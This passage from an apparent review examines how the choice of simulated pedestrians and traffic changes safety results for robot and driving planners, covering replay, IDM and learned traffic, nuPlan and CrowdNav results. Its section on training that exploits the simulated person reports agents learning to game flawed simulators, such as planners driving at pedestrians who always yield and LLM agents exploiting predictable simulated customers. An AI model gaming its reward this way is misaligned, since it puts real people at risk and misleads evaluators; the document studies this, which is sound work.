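*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses this pairing to show that the distances add up over independent steps. Lobel and Parr (2024) give the sharper form, with the power of T, in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The simulation lemma is a standard result in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that bounds the error from evaluating a policy (a rule for choosing actions) in an imperfect model of the world.

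Zhang and colleagues' runs last 8 seconds at ten steps per second, so T is 80. If ε were 0.001, which would be a remarkably good model of a human, Tε would be 0.08, and the sharper form would give 0.077. Even if the simulated test had no collisions, the theorem would allow a real collision rate of up to 7.7% per run. To certify a rate below 1%, ε would have to be about 0.000125, or one step in 8,000.

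Running more simulations doesn't reduce the error caused by unrealistic reactions. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) bounds a robot's true failure rate by the simulated rate plus an allowance for the sim-to-real gap. A million runs without a failure would determine the simulated rate to within a few in a million, but the allowance would stay the same.

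The theorem's 8% is a worst case, not a prediction of the error. Lobel and Parr constructed an example that reaches their limit, so nobody can tighten it without further assumptions. For pedestrians, the equivalent example is a real person who has a 1 in 1,000 chance at every step of doing something that makes a collision certain, and a simulated person who never does it. Most real discrepancies are harmless. Total variation can also reach its maximum of 1 over a trivial difference, such as a simulated person who always walks exactly one millimetre per second faster than the real one, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out testing with simulated people, but it does mean that realism at each step is very weak evidence of a low collision rate. Measuring how often people avoid each type of conflict would be more informative, although estimating a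 failure rate of a few per cent takes many trials.

Replacing the largest error with an average can make the bound less pessimistic. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives a version that weights each situation's error by how often the robot's policy leads to it, so errors in situations the robot never enters don't count. But the accuracy of a simulated person then depends on which robot they meet. A pedestrian model that is good enough for planner A may be useless for planner B, and may no longer be good enough for planner A after developers train that planner further.

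### Training that exploits the simulated person

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that simulated pedestrians always step aside for a robot approaching in plain view, while real ones do so 97% of the time. A planner that causes 20 such conflicts per 1,000 encounters would have no collisions in simulation and an average of 0.6 with real people. Its developers then train it in the same simulation to reach its goal quickly, with a heavy penalty for collisions. Driving straight at simulated people saves time and never incurs the penalty, so the training encourages it. If conflicts rise to 400 per 1,000 encounters, the simulated collision rate is still zero, but there would be an average of 12 collisions with real people. The error in the measured collision rate has grown twentyfold, although the pedestrian model has not changed.

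Tuning by hand can have the same effect. If developers try 50 settings and keep the one with the best simulated score, they select partly for safety and partly for risky behavior that doesn't lower the score because the simulated people react unrealistically.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) was an early demonstration with people. It used a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, in which two players share a kitchen and deliver soup together. Some agents were trained with copies of themselves and others with a model that imitated human players, and then they were paired with 60 people. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained with copies had usually learned to move as if everyone went round in one particular direction. People had no preferred direction, so the agents often bumped into them and kept doing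 so until the human gave way. Agents trained with the imitation model scored better with people in three of the five kitchens and about as well in the other two.

Carroll and colleagues explain why expecting perfect behavior is a bigger problem in cooperation than in competition. An agent that expects a perfect opponent can only gain from the opponent's mistakes, but if it expects a perfect partner, the partner's mistakes hurt both of them. Avoiding a collision is cooperative in this sense, so a robot that relies on pedestrians to react perfectly can collide with one who doesn't.

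Imitating real people did not fully solve the problem. In one kitchen, the agent left most of the hard work to the imitation model. Carroll and colleagues warned that such a model becomes unreliable outside the situations in its human data, and that reinforcement learning "will exploit" this. The human players also adapted to the agents' habits, so the differences were smaller with people than in simulation. Mistakes made while adapting are harmless in a game, but a pedestrian may not get a second chance. In more recent work with the same game, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) pairs agents from six training methods with 73 people as well as with imitation models.

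Agents can also learn to exploit language models that play customers. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained two customer-service agents with the same simulated customer, set to a different temperature for each agent. Temperature controls how much a language model's wording varies. The agent with the more predictable customer earned higher rewards in training. Its score on a retail test stayed high throughout with the original customer, but when a different language model played the customer, its score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the more varied customer earned lower rewards in training but eventually overtook the first agent in the test with the unfamiliar customer.

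That experiment compared one simulated customer with another, so it doesn't show how real people would have judged the agents. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested assistants with real people in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant against different user simulators, keeping everything else the same, including the scoring. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real users had written to chatbots. Then 283 participants wrote blog posts and other texts with two assistants side by side, choosing the better response at each turn.

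| Assistant | Score with the instructed simulator | Score with the simulator trained on human messages | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the instructed simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the simulator trained on human messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the instructed simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points out of 100 but hardly changed how much people liked the assistant. The simulator also gave this assistant nearly the same score as one trained with a more humanlike simulator, although people preferred the second assistant 57% of the time in direct comparisons. The study measured preferences in writing tasks, where a bad response does little harm. But nothing in the mechanism is specific to writing, so there is the same reason to distrust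 a safety score from the simulator used in training.

One precaution is to test a system with simulated people it did not meet in training. In *MIMESIS* (2026), agents trained with a simulator that had learned from human conversations did better with all nine unfamiliar user models than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The paper proposes judging simulators by how well such gains carry over, as well as by their resemblance to people. But all nine user models were language models. If they share a weakness, such as the readiness to volunteer information that Zhou and colleagues found in simulated customers, an agent can rely on it with all of them and fail with people.

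### Replay as a worst case

A replayed person never reacts to help avoid a collision. If real people can only do better than that, a collision rate measured with replay is an upper limit, and a planner that passes the test should be safe. This makes replay reasonable for a quick check, because a planner that hits nobody even when nobody gives way can avoid some conflicts on its own. But as the ranking example shows, the upper limit can be much further from the true rate for one planner than for another, so developers who choose the planner with the lower limit may choose the more dangerous one.

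Replay can also reward excessive caution. Yadav and Meisen (2026) point out in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* that an automated vehicle can wait for a gap that the recording is bound to contain. On a real road, a vehicle that never negotiates for space may block a junction or wait a long time at the end of a slip road.

*SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021) tested a planner that had learned by imitating human drivers, first with replayed traffic and then with reactive cars controlled by a neural network. Rear collisions fell from 60 with replay to 2 with the reactive cars, which suggests that most of them happened because replayed cars failed to brake. But errors of passiveness rose from 32 to 124. The planner had learned to treat the movement of other cars as its cue to drive. Replayed cars set off on time whatever the planner does, so replay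 can hide this fault even though it exaggerates the number of rear collisions.

Replayed traffic has some value in training. Yadav and Meisen trained planners with replayed cars, reactive cars or an equal mixture of both, and the mixture did best at four of the six replanning rates they tried. For planners that replanned once a second, the collision rates per six-second run were 2.24% after training with replay, 2.10% with reactive cars and 2.00% with the mixture. These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. In the last two seconds of a run, training with replay worked better than training with reactive cars, perhaps because the simulated drivers gradually became passive while the recorded ones remained assertive. However, all the final tests used replayed cars, so they don't show whether the planners would do equally well in traffic that responds.

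The more serious problem for a worst-case test is that people can do worse than not react. Two people who meet in a corridor sometimes step to the same side. A startled pedestrian may jump back into the path of a robot that was about to pass behind them, and a driver who brakes in alarm may be hit by the car behind. None of these encounters is a conflict in the sense used so far, because everyone would have been fine if the person had simply carried on. They need a separate term in the formula:

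collision rate = c₁ · (1 − a₁) + c₂ · (1 − a₂) + s · b

where s is the share of encounters that would end safely without any reaction but in which the robot startles or confuses the person, and b is the chance that the person's reaction then causes a collision. Replay sets b to zero. Suppose a third invented planner never causes a conflict but passes so close and so fast that it startles 50 people in 1,000 encounters, and 4% of them step the wrong way. Its collision rate with replay is zero, and among people it is 2 in 1,000.

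## Driving planners tested against different simulated traffic

Researchers can measure how much the choice of simulated people affects a test result by changing only those people and keeping the system and the situations fixed. Automated driving suits this kind of experiment because researchers can rerun the same recorded street scene with replayed cars, cars that follow a formula, or cars controlled by a neural network. Changing the traffic sometimes shifts a planner's score by ten points or more out of 100, and it may reverse the ranking of two planners. No real driver responds to the planner in any of these experiments, so they show how much the choice of traffic affects the score but not which traffic gives the right score.

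### The Intelligent Driver Model

Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing, who had earlier helped to create the social force model, published IDM in 2000 in a study of traffic jams. It sets a car's acceleration as follows:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

On an empty road only the first two terms matter. The car accelerates at up to a, and less and less as its speed v approaches the desired speed v₀. The last term makes it brake when the gap s to the car ahead is too small compared with the desired gap s*, which is

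s* = s₀ + v · T + v · Δv / (2 · √(a · b))

Here s₀ is the gap the driver leaves when stopped, T is the time gap the driver prefers to keep behind the car ahead, Δv is the speed at which the gap is closing, and b is a comfortable braking rate.

A simulated driver might have a desired speed of 15 metres per second, a time gap T of 1.5 seconds, a minimum distance s₀ of 2 metres, a maximum acceleration a of 1 metre per second squared and a comfortable braking rate b of 2 metres per second squared. This driver settles about 19 metres behind a car travelling at 10 metres per second and matches its speed. If an automated vehicle then pulls in 10 metres ahead, also at 10 metres per second, the simulated driver immediately brakes at 2.1 metres per second squared and drops back until the gap is about 19 metres again. A real driver might notice late, or speed up to keep the vehicle out.

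In nuPlan, an IDM car starts with the position and speed of a recorded car and then follows the centre line of its lane. The formula controls only its speed. Pedestrians and cyclists still follow their recordings.

Researchers disagree about whether IDM cars yield too much or too little. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, call them "overly accommodating" and say that replayed cars make real drivers look far more aggressive than they are. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, object that IDM cars are often uncooperative at junctions. The formula can produce both behaviours, because an IDM car reacts promptly to whatever is ahead of it in its lane but ignores a vehicle coming from the side until that vehicle is in its way. Peng and colleagues show a junction scene in which an IDM car keeps to the centre of its lane and cuts into the automated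 vehicle's path, where a human driver would probably have moved over a little. At the same junction, the car coming from the right always forces its way through, regardless of the automated vehicle.

### nuPlan's closed-loop score

Karnchanachari and colleagues calculate a planner's score in each scenario by multiplying a weighted average by four factors. The factors penalise at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving against the traffic and failing to make progress. Any of them can reduce the score to zero. The average gives a weight of 5 to keeping a safe time to collision, 5 to progress along the route, 4 to obeying the speed limit and 2 to comfort.

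Suppose a vehicle has no major failure, keeps a safe distance and obeys the speed limit, but makes only 80% of the expected progress and brakes uncomfortably hard. Its score is (5 + 4 + 4 + 0)/16, or 0.81. The planner's overall score is the average over all scenarios, and most later papers multiply it by 100.

A planner can therefore lose about nine points by crashing in nine more scenarios out of 100, or by making about 30% less progress in all of them. Only the crashes would be a safety problem, but readers can't tell from the overall score which of the two happened.

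### Replacing replayed cars with IDM cars

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) ran several planners through 1,118 nuPlan scenarios of 15 seconds each, first among replayed cars and then among IDM cars. They reported collisions and progress separately, so readers can see why a score changed.

PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that uses IDM to propose several ways of driving along its lane, simulates each and picks the one that scores best. PlanTF and Diffusion Planner are neural networks that learned to imitate human drivers, while CaRL learned by trial and error to complete its route. In the last row of the table, the automated vehicle follows the recorded human driver's path. The first figure in each cell is for replayed traffic and the second is for IDM traffic, and the best possible result is 100.

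| Drive | Overall score | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Route completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 → 92.1 | 98.1 → 97.9 | 92.1 → 90.3 |
| CaRL | 91.3 → 90.6 | 97.4 → 97.1 | 94.4 → 91.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.6 → 82.7 | 95.9 → 93.1 | 94.2 → 85.9 |
| PlanTF | 84.6 → 76.1 | 94.2 → 95.2 | 90.7 → 77.2 |
| Recorded human drive | 93.5 → 80.3 | 98.8 → 85.6 | 99.0 → 99.0 |

PlanTF lost 8.5 points overall, apparently mostly because it didn't get as far. Its collision figure improved slightly. Jaeger and colleagues explain that planners trained by imitation were trained only on replayed traffic and adapt poorly to IDM cars. Bergamini and colleagues tested a planner that waited for other cars to move before it set off. IDM cars don't set off when the recorded ones did, so that cue may come late or not at all. This could explain PlanTF's result, but whether PlanTF has this fault is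 a guess.

Which planner scores higher can also depend on the simulated traffic. *MDG* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists results from the same benchmark for PlanTF and a simple planner that drives by the IDM formula itself. Among replayed cars, PlanTF scored 84.27 and the simple planner 75.60. Among IDM cars, PlanTF was slightly behind, with 76.95 to 77.33. On a second set of scenarios, PlanTF stayed ahead in both kinds of traffic, but its lead shrank from 15 points among replayed cars to 5 among IDM cars.

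Karnchanachari and colleagues had warned that an IDM planner may have an unfair advantage in IDM traffic because the planner and the other cars rely on similar assumptions. In their tests, the IDM planner's score rose from 0.73 to 0.76 when IDM cars replaced the replayed ones, while the scores of their two learned planners each fell by 0.01.

Adding rules to a learned planner seems to make it less sensitive to changes in the simulated traffic. In Huang and colleagues' table, the score of PLUTO, another planner that learned from human drivers, fell from 88.89 to 78.11. Jaeger and colleagues tested a version of PLUTO with PDM-Closed's scoring step, so it simulated its learned proposals before choosing one. That version's score fell only from 92.6 to 89.7.

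Yadav and Meisen argue for using replay in final tests anyway because, if the other cars react, a planner's result depends partly on how accurately the traffic model predicts their reactions, which makes planners harder to compare. Replay does make a test easy to reproduce. But PlanTF's lead over the IDM planner in replayed traffic also depends on the assumption that other drivers never react.

### Replacing IDM cars with learned cars

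Peng and colleagues replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with cars controlled by a diffusion model, a neural network that gradually turns random noise into plausible movements. The cars update their movements ten times a second in response to what the automated vehicle does. They can change lanes or move aside, which IDM cars cannot.

However, the diffusion model controls only the surrounding cars that rank highest under a formula based on their distance from the automated vehicle and how much their speed and direction differ from its own. The other cars repeat their recorded movements.

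The table shows overall scores for the same planners in both kinds of traffic. The hard scenarios concentrate on unusual situations.

| Drive | Random scenarios, IDM cars | Random scenarios, learned cars | Hard scenarios, IDM cars | Hard scenarios, learned cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM planner | 72.42 | 70.75 | 62.26 | 57.49 |
| PDM-Closed | 91.64 | 90.62 | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| RasterModel | 68.64 | 66.28 | 52.44 | 51.12 |
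| PlanTF | 78.86 | 84.98 | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83.21 | 88.46 | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| Recorded human drive | 75.86 | 94.25 | 68.80 | 85.85 |

On the random scenarios, PDM-Closed leads PlanTF by 13 points among IDM cars and by 6 among learned cars. On the hard scenarios, it leads by 15 points among IDM cars but trails by 6 among learned cars. Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners had benefited from the simplicity of IDM traffic and that their own test is fairer. Most of the learned planners gained points in the switch to learned cars, but RasterModel, a neural network that plans from an overhead picture of the scene, lost points on both sets of scenarios.

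The reversal doesn't show that PlanTF is safer. A planner scores zero in a scenario if it has a severe collision, leaves the road, drives the wrong way or makes almost no progress. Peng and colleagues report that on the hard scenarios with learned cars, PDM-Closed avoided a zero in 80.88% of scenarios and PlanTF in 79.41%. PlanTF overtook PDM-Closed because it averaged about 92 points in the scenarios where it avoided a zero, while PDM-Closed averaged about 83. The paper gives no comparable percentages for IDM traffic, so it isn't clear whether the change of traffic affected the two planners' rates of zero scores differently.

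Peng and colleagues also compared the kinds of traffic directly, with Diffusion Planner driving the automated vehicle for 8 seconds on the hard scenarios. IDM cars collided with one another less than half as often as the learned cars did, but collisions involving the automated vehicle were about 60% more common among IDM cars. These results fit IDM's formula, which keeps cars in the same lane apart but does not account for a vehicle coming from the side. They may also reflect how well Diffusion Planner drives among learned cars.

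### Why the recorded human drive scores so badly among IDM cars

Among IDM cars, the recorded human drive scored 75.86 on the random scenarios, nearly 16 points less than PDM-Closed. Among learned cars it scored 94.25, more than any planner. These scores don't show that IDM traffic is unfair to good drivers or that learned traffic is a fairer test of them, because no human is driving in the test. A controller steers the vehicle along the path that a human once took, whatever the other cars do. This is the reverse of a test with replayed traffic, since the other cars can react and the vehicle being scored cannot.

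Suppose two cars are waiting at a red light, 3 metres apart, with the recorded human driving the second. In the recording, the first car pulled away at 2 metres per second squared, and the human followed a second later at the same rate. In the simulation, an IDM car with the settings used earlier replaces the first car and pulls away at only 1 metre per second squared. A human driver would have waited a little longer, but the second car still follows the recorded path and hits the IDM car after just under 5 seconds. The second car is at fault, so the scenario scores zero.

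Jaeger and colleagues' figures support this explanation. When IDM cars replaced the replayed ones, the recorded human drive's overall score fell by 13.2 points. Its collision score also fell by 13.2 points and its route completion stayed the same, so collisions seem to account for the entire loss.

The high score among learned cars has a similar cause. Many of those cars are replayed, and the others learned to move as recorded cars do, so the old path usually still fits. The score of 94.25 is close to the 93.5 that Jaeger and colleagues measured with every car replayed, although they used different scenarios. It shows that the learned traffic stays close to the recording when the automated vehicle does too, but it is little evidence of how the traffic responds to a planner that departs from the recording.

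### Waymo's measure of realism

The best-known measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles recordings comes from a competition run by the robotaxi company Waymo. Montali and colleagues didn't simply count collisions, because cars that never move would have none. Measuring the distance between simulated and recorded paths is also flawed, because drivers in the same situation can reasonably do different things.

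The competition instead scores a simulator by how probable it makes the recorded behaviour. The simulator receives about one second of recorded traffic with up to 128 road users and produces 32 continuations, which can differ, each lasting 8 seconds. As a simplified example, suppose a recorded car was doing 8 metres per second at a certain moment. If the simulated car is doing about 8 in half of the continuations, the recorded speed has a probability of about 0.5 and the simulator scores well. If the simulated car has usually stopped by then, the simulator scores badly.

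*UniMM* (2025) lists the nine quantities that the measure covers. Four describe motion: speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration. Three describe how road users interact: the distance to the nearest object, the time to collision and whether a collision happens. The last two are the distance to the edge of the road and whether a vehicle leaves it. A weighted average gives a score between 0 and 1, with more weight on collisions because they are critical for safety, as *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains.

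Learned simulators score higher on this measure than rule-based ones. SUMO, a widely used program whose cars follow rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). The learned simulator SMART scored 0.761 on the same version. On the 2025 version, the top four in Huang and colleagues' table are almost tied, with scores from 0.7844 to 0.7858.

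The competition's rules require entrants to keep control of the automated vehicle separate from control of everyone else, so that someone could plug in a different planner. But Zhang and colleagues point out that during scoring, the entrant's own simulator also drives the automated vehicle and can coordinate everyone's movements. A simulator can therefore score very highly even if its drivers would respond badly to an unfamiliar planner.

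### When the automated vehicle departs from the recording

Zhang and colleagues created ReactSim-Bench to test this. They looked for nuPlan scenes with other vehicles close by and ran Diffusion Planner 16 times in each, without telling it where to go. Then they discarded paths that stayed close to the recording, left the road or didn't affect anyone, and checked the rest by hand. In 937 of the 2,636 final scenarios, the vehicle mainly changes its timing, for example by braking where the human did not. In 900 it takes a different position across the road, and in 799 it goes in a different direction.

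Replayed traffic collides with the automated vehicle in 83.46% of these scenarios, a high rate because the scenarios were selected for conflict. The learned simulators did much better, but not as well as expected from their realism. When SMART controlled every vehicle, an average of 0.0125 surrounding cars per scenario hit the automated vehicle and were at fault. The average rose to 0.1419 when the automated vehicle followed a path that SMART did not generate, which raised the total across all scenarios from about 33 collisions to about 374.

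CATK is a version of SMART with extra training on its own simulated runs. This brought it slightly closer to the recordings and reduced collisions by about a quarter when it controlled every vehicle. But with an outside vehicle, it averaged 0.1426 collisions per scenario, or about two more collisions than SMART in total across all 2,636 scenarios. That is practically a tie, so the extra training didn't improve the reactions or clearly worsen them.

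Two other simulators, VBD and MTR, show a clearer difference. When each controlled everything, VBD's cars stayed within 1.16 metres of the recorded paths on average, compared with 2.55 metres for MTR's. But VBD's cars caused 56% more collisions with the outside vehicle than MTR's did, although fewer of them came within half a second of hitting it. A simulator can therefore match recorded driving more closely without reacting better, and two measures of its reactions can disagree.

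Older results from Bergamini and colleagues are consistent with this. They tested whether simulated cars would stop for a stationary car in their lane. When they increased the training data from 100 to 1,000 hours, the average error in the cars' positions after 5 seconds fell from 3.19 to 2.99 metres, but the share of scenes without a collision stayed at 97%.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an automated vehicle on a slip road joins the main road earlier than the human driver did in the recording, and the car behind has to make room. When CTG controls the car behind, it carries on almost as in the recording and hits the automated vehicle. When CATK controls it, it slows down, but not enough. It brakes in time only when TrajTok, another learned simulator, controls it.

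A developer who tunes a simulator's settings for realism alone could make its cars react worse to the outside vehicle. One such setting is how often the simulator checks the traffic, since it can plan several steps at once and carry them out before looking again. Checking more often generally improves the cars' reactions, because they can respond sooner to what the outside vehicle is doing. In Waymo's competition, checking less often tends to give a better realism score, because each new plan is a chance to drift further from the recording and there is no outside vehicle to react to. The organisers therefore had to set a minimum frequency.

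The collision counts in ReactSim-Bench measure how well simulated drivers cope on their own, so they don't predict how often a planner would crash. The automated vehicle follows a path fixed in advance and never brakes to help the other driver, whereas a real planner often would. The counts also leave out collisions for which the surrounding car is not to blame.

A low collision count also doesn't mean that the simulated drivers are humanlike. In the recordings, 0.16% of the changes in speed from one step to the next were greater than 6 metres per second squared, the limit the researchers set for feasible driving, compared with 9.74% for SMART's cars. Some of these changes may be harmless jerks in the simulated motion, but others may have prevented collisions that a real car could not have avoided. Simulated drivers could also stay within the limit and still avoid collisions more reliably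 than people do. A driver who stopped whenever another vehicle came within 30 metres would rarely hit anything, and a pushy planner would look as safe among such drivers as the delivery robot did among pedestrians who always stepped aside.

Zhang and colleagues had no recordings of what human drivers do when the automated vehicle takes the altered path, because nobody has driven those scenes. Peng and colleagues had the same problem whenever a planner left the human driver's path.

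### Planners and traffic with the same training data

PlanTF and Diffusion Planner learned from nuPlan's recordings, as did Peng and colleagues' simulated drivers. The planners may score well in the new traffic because it is more like real traffic, or because they picked up the same habits and mistakes as the simulated drivers. In the second case, they would have the same kind of advantage among cars driven by learned models that an IDM planner has among IDM cars.

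A simulator can share a planner's mistakes. Bergamini and colleagues found that the neural network controlling their simulated traffic, like the planner they were testing, relied on the movement of other cars as a cue to drive. Their simulator still exposed this fault in the planner, because all the cars ended up waiting. A simulator is less likely to expose a shared behavior that works well as long as every car does it, such as always leaving a gap for merging cars.

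In the extreme case, a planner is tested among copies of itself. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested several planners this way and also among replayed human drivers, in 9-second scenarios. One planner had learned entirely by driving among copies of itself. When it was tested among copies, 1.0% of the cars it controlled had a collision. Among replayed humans, 2.7% had a collision, and 2.1% had one that was the planner's fault. Another version also learned among copies, but the researchers trained it to stay close to 30 hours of human driving too. Its collision rate per car was 0.0% among copies, rounded to one decimal place, and 1.4% among replayed humans.

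Part of the increase comes from replayed cars that rear-end the planner's car. But the version with human data was at fault in 0.8% of the runs among replayed humans, so a test among copies would have missed some of the planner's own errors.

But driving like the surrounding traffic helps a planner only if the shared habits work. When SMART was the planner, 6.1% of its cars collided among copies of SMART, compared with 4.4% among replayed humans. More than half of its cars left the road when SMART drove all of them. PlanTF's gain of 13 points on the hard scenarios could therefore come from more realistic traffic, shared habits or both, and the scores alone don't show which.

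## Robot navigation results in simulation and among real pedestrians

Robots that move at walking pace are slow enough to test among real people as well as simulated ones. In simulation, a planner's collision rate can rise from zero to more than half of all runs when the crowd does not react to the robot. A trial with people could in principle show which figure is closer to the real rate. But field trials tend to count emergency stops or startled pedestrians instead of collisions, and many are too small to measure a rate of a few per cent.

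### Crowds that can or cannot see the robot

CrowdNav, the simulator in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, places people around a circle with a radius of 4 metres and sends each to the opposite side. They steer by ORCA, with parameters that vary from person to person, and the robot has to cross among them. In one setting people react only to each other, and in the other they also react to the robot. The table shows how often the robot collided with a person, as a percentage of the 500 runs in each setting.

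| Planner | People ignore the robot | People react to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 57 | 0 |
| CADRL | 22 | 3 |
| LSTM-RL | 3 | 2 |
| SARL | 0 | 1 |
| LM-SARL | 0 | 0 |

All the planners except ORCA learned by trial and error. CADRL considers one pedestrian at a time, while SARL and LM-SARL, which the paper introduced, consider the whole crowd.

The ORCA robot, which relies on pedestrians to do half of the avoiding, has by far the most collisions in one crowd and none in the other. Its ranking against CADRL reverses between the two crowds, much as the ranking of the two invented planners did.

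However, the robots' settings changed along with the crowd. For the tests in which people react, *Crowd-Robot Interaction* added 10 centimetres to the radius that the ORCA robot uses in its calculations, to keep it at a comfortable distance. In the earlier head-on example, one extra centimetre was enough to prevent a collision, so the lack of this margin when people ignore the robot may explain part of the 57%. For the tests in which people ignore the robot, the researchers also removed the learned planners' penalty for passing uncomfortably close, so those planners' results reflect different training goals as well as different crowds.

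*Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021), a survey, used the CrowdNav code for an experiment similar to the delivery robot in the opening example. A robot with no sensors had to cross crowds of 5 to 49 simulated people, with 100 random starting arrangements for each crowd size. Among ORCA pedestrians, it reached its goal sooner than a robot that steered by ORCA, at every crowd density. Among social force pedestrians, it collided in more than 70% of cases. Another robot drove straight ahead and stopped whenever someone was within 0.2 metres. It also beat the ORCA robot among ORCA pedestrians, but it failed to reach its goal in dense social force crowds.

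The survey concludes that testing a planner only among ORCA pedestrians shows little about how well it works, and that the social force results are closer to what would happen in reality. The first conclusion follows directly from the experiment. The second is plausible, since a robot without sensors ought to hit people, but the survey did not check it with real pedestrians. In some versions of the social force model, pedestrians react only at the last moment, so the 70% figure could be much too high.

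Some researchers make ORCA crowds less cooperative. In *Ratatouille*, Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025) collected 11 hours of driving data on a busy campus, where they met people who blocked the robot on purpose and people absorbed in their phones. To simulate both, they greatly reduced the safety margin of a third of the moving pedestrians. These simulated pedestrians pass closer to the robot but still avoid it, whereas a real phone user may not, and someone who wants to block it will walk towards it.

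### Crowds replayed from recordings

In *SocNavBench*, Biswas, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested robots among replayed pedestrians in 33 scenes lasting up to a minute and averaging 44 people each. A robot that steered by the social force model hit nobody. A robot using ORCA hit someone in 8 scenes, and one using SA-CADRL, a variant of CADRL, hit someone in 14. A robot that ignored pedestrians hit someone in 23.

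ORCA did better than the CADRL variant in this test, but much worse than CADRL in the CrowdNav crowd that ignored the robot. The pedestrians didn't react to the robot in either test. But Biswas and colleagues had set their ORCA robot to make the whole change in velocity needed to avoid a collision, instead of half, because replayed people would not make the rest. That may explain the different results, although with only 33 scenes, the gap between 8 and 14 could also be due to chance.

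Biswas and colleagues defend replay by arguing that a considerate robot should not make people leave the path they would have taken without it. A collision with a replayed pedestrian therefore means that the robot got in someone's way, even if a real person would have stepped aside. They think this standard suits streams of people in a wide space but not a supermarket aisle, where people normally move over for one another.

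*Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison of pedestrian models. The researchers turned videos of city walks into simulated scenes and trained three versions of one planner, each among a different kind of pedestrian. The first kind replays the recorded paths. The second follows the same paths but moves aside according to the social force model. The third uses Trajectron++, a neural network that takes the robot into account when predicting where people will go next. The researchers then tested each version among all three kinds of pedestrian in the same 2,155 scenes. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the robot collided with a pedestrian.

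| Pedestrians in training | Tested with replay | Tested with social force | Tested with Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 4.4 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Social force | 21.1 | 7.6 | 21.8 |
| Trajectron++ | 5.7 | 2.3 | 5.2 |

Replacing replayed pedestrians with social force pedestrians reduced every version's collisions by about 60% but did not change how the versions ranked. The three versions differ only in their training, so this fits the earlier argument that simulation is more trustworthy for comparing similar planners. Trajectron++ pedestrians could react to the robot, but they gave nearly the same collision rates as replayed ones, so their reactions evidently did little to prevent collisions.

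The version trained among social force pedestrians had the most collisions everywhere, even among the kind of pedestrian it had trained with. Learning to rely on people stepping aside cannot be the only reason, because it should then have done well among those pedestrians. The 2021 survey likewise found that planners trained among social force pedestrians moved faster and hit more people than those trained among ORCA pedestrians.

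The collision rates also depend on what counts as a collision. As a check, Wang and colleagues moved the simulated robot along the path of the person who had carried the camera. The simulator registered a collision with a pedestrian in 21% of scenes, although people filming a city walk presumably bump into someone far less often. The robot's 70 by 50 centimetre footprint and errors in positions estimated from video may both contribute. A planner's 4.4% collision rate in these scenes therefore doesn't show that it is five times as safe as a human walker.

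Wang and colleagues also ran longer-trained versions of the planners in Arena, another simulator whose pedestrians follow the social force model. The version trained with replay hit a pedestrian in 13.8% of 160 runs, compared with 1.8% among the social force pedestrians in the video scenes. The crowds, the routes and the robot all differed, so the higher collision rate may not be due to how the pedestrians reacted.

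### A robot in a university cafeteria

Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, sent a robot on a 6-metre route through a university cafeteria at lunchtime, between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. They attempted around 800 runs in about three months and collected 488. An operator stayed within a few metres and stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. They counted each such run as unsafe, so the main result measures emergency stops per run, not collisions.

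One planner predicted where each person would go without considering that people react to the robot. It was unsafe in 80 of 126 runs (63%). Another predicted how the people and the robot would make room for each other. It was unsafe in 21 of 108 runs (19%). Trautman and colleagues conclude that a model of cooperation makes a robot more than three times as safe. However, the first planner happened to face denser crowds. Their counts for each level of crowding imply that the cooperative planner would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs if it had faced the same mix of crowds as the first. It would then be about twice as safe, which is still a large advantage.

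Assuming that people would not react made the robot less safe here, though it may seem the cautious choice. The planner found few clear paths through the crowd and crept along the walls, where it could not steer precisely enough. A third planner could only drive straight ahead or stop. It never needed an emergency stop, but it came to a standstill when there were more than about 0.55 people per square metre.

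Trautman and colleagues also tried reciprocal velocity obstacles, the method from which ORCA developed, but abandoned it. The robot behaved erratically because its data on people's positions was noisy, and it sometimes failed to respond to a single person walking straight at it. They also objected that the method assumes everyone chooses velocities by the same rule, which people don't. The ORCA robot in CrowdNav had neither problem, since it received exact positions and moved among pedestrians who all followed ORCA.

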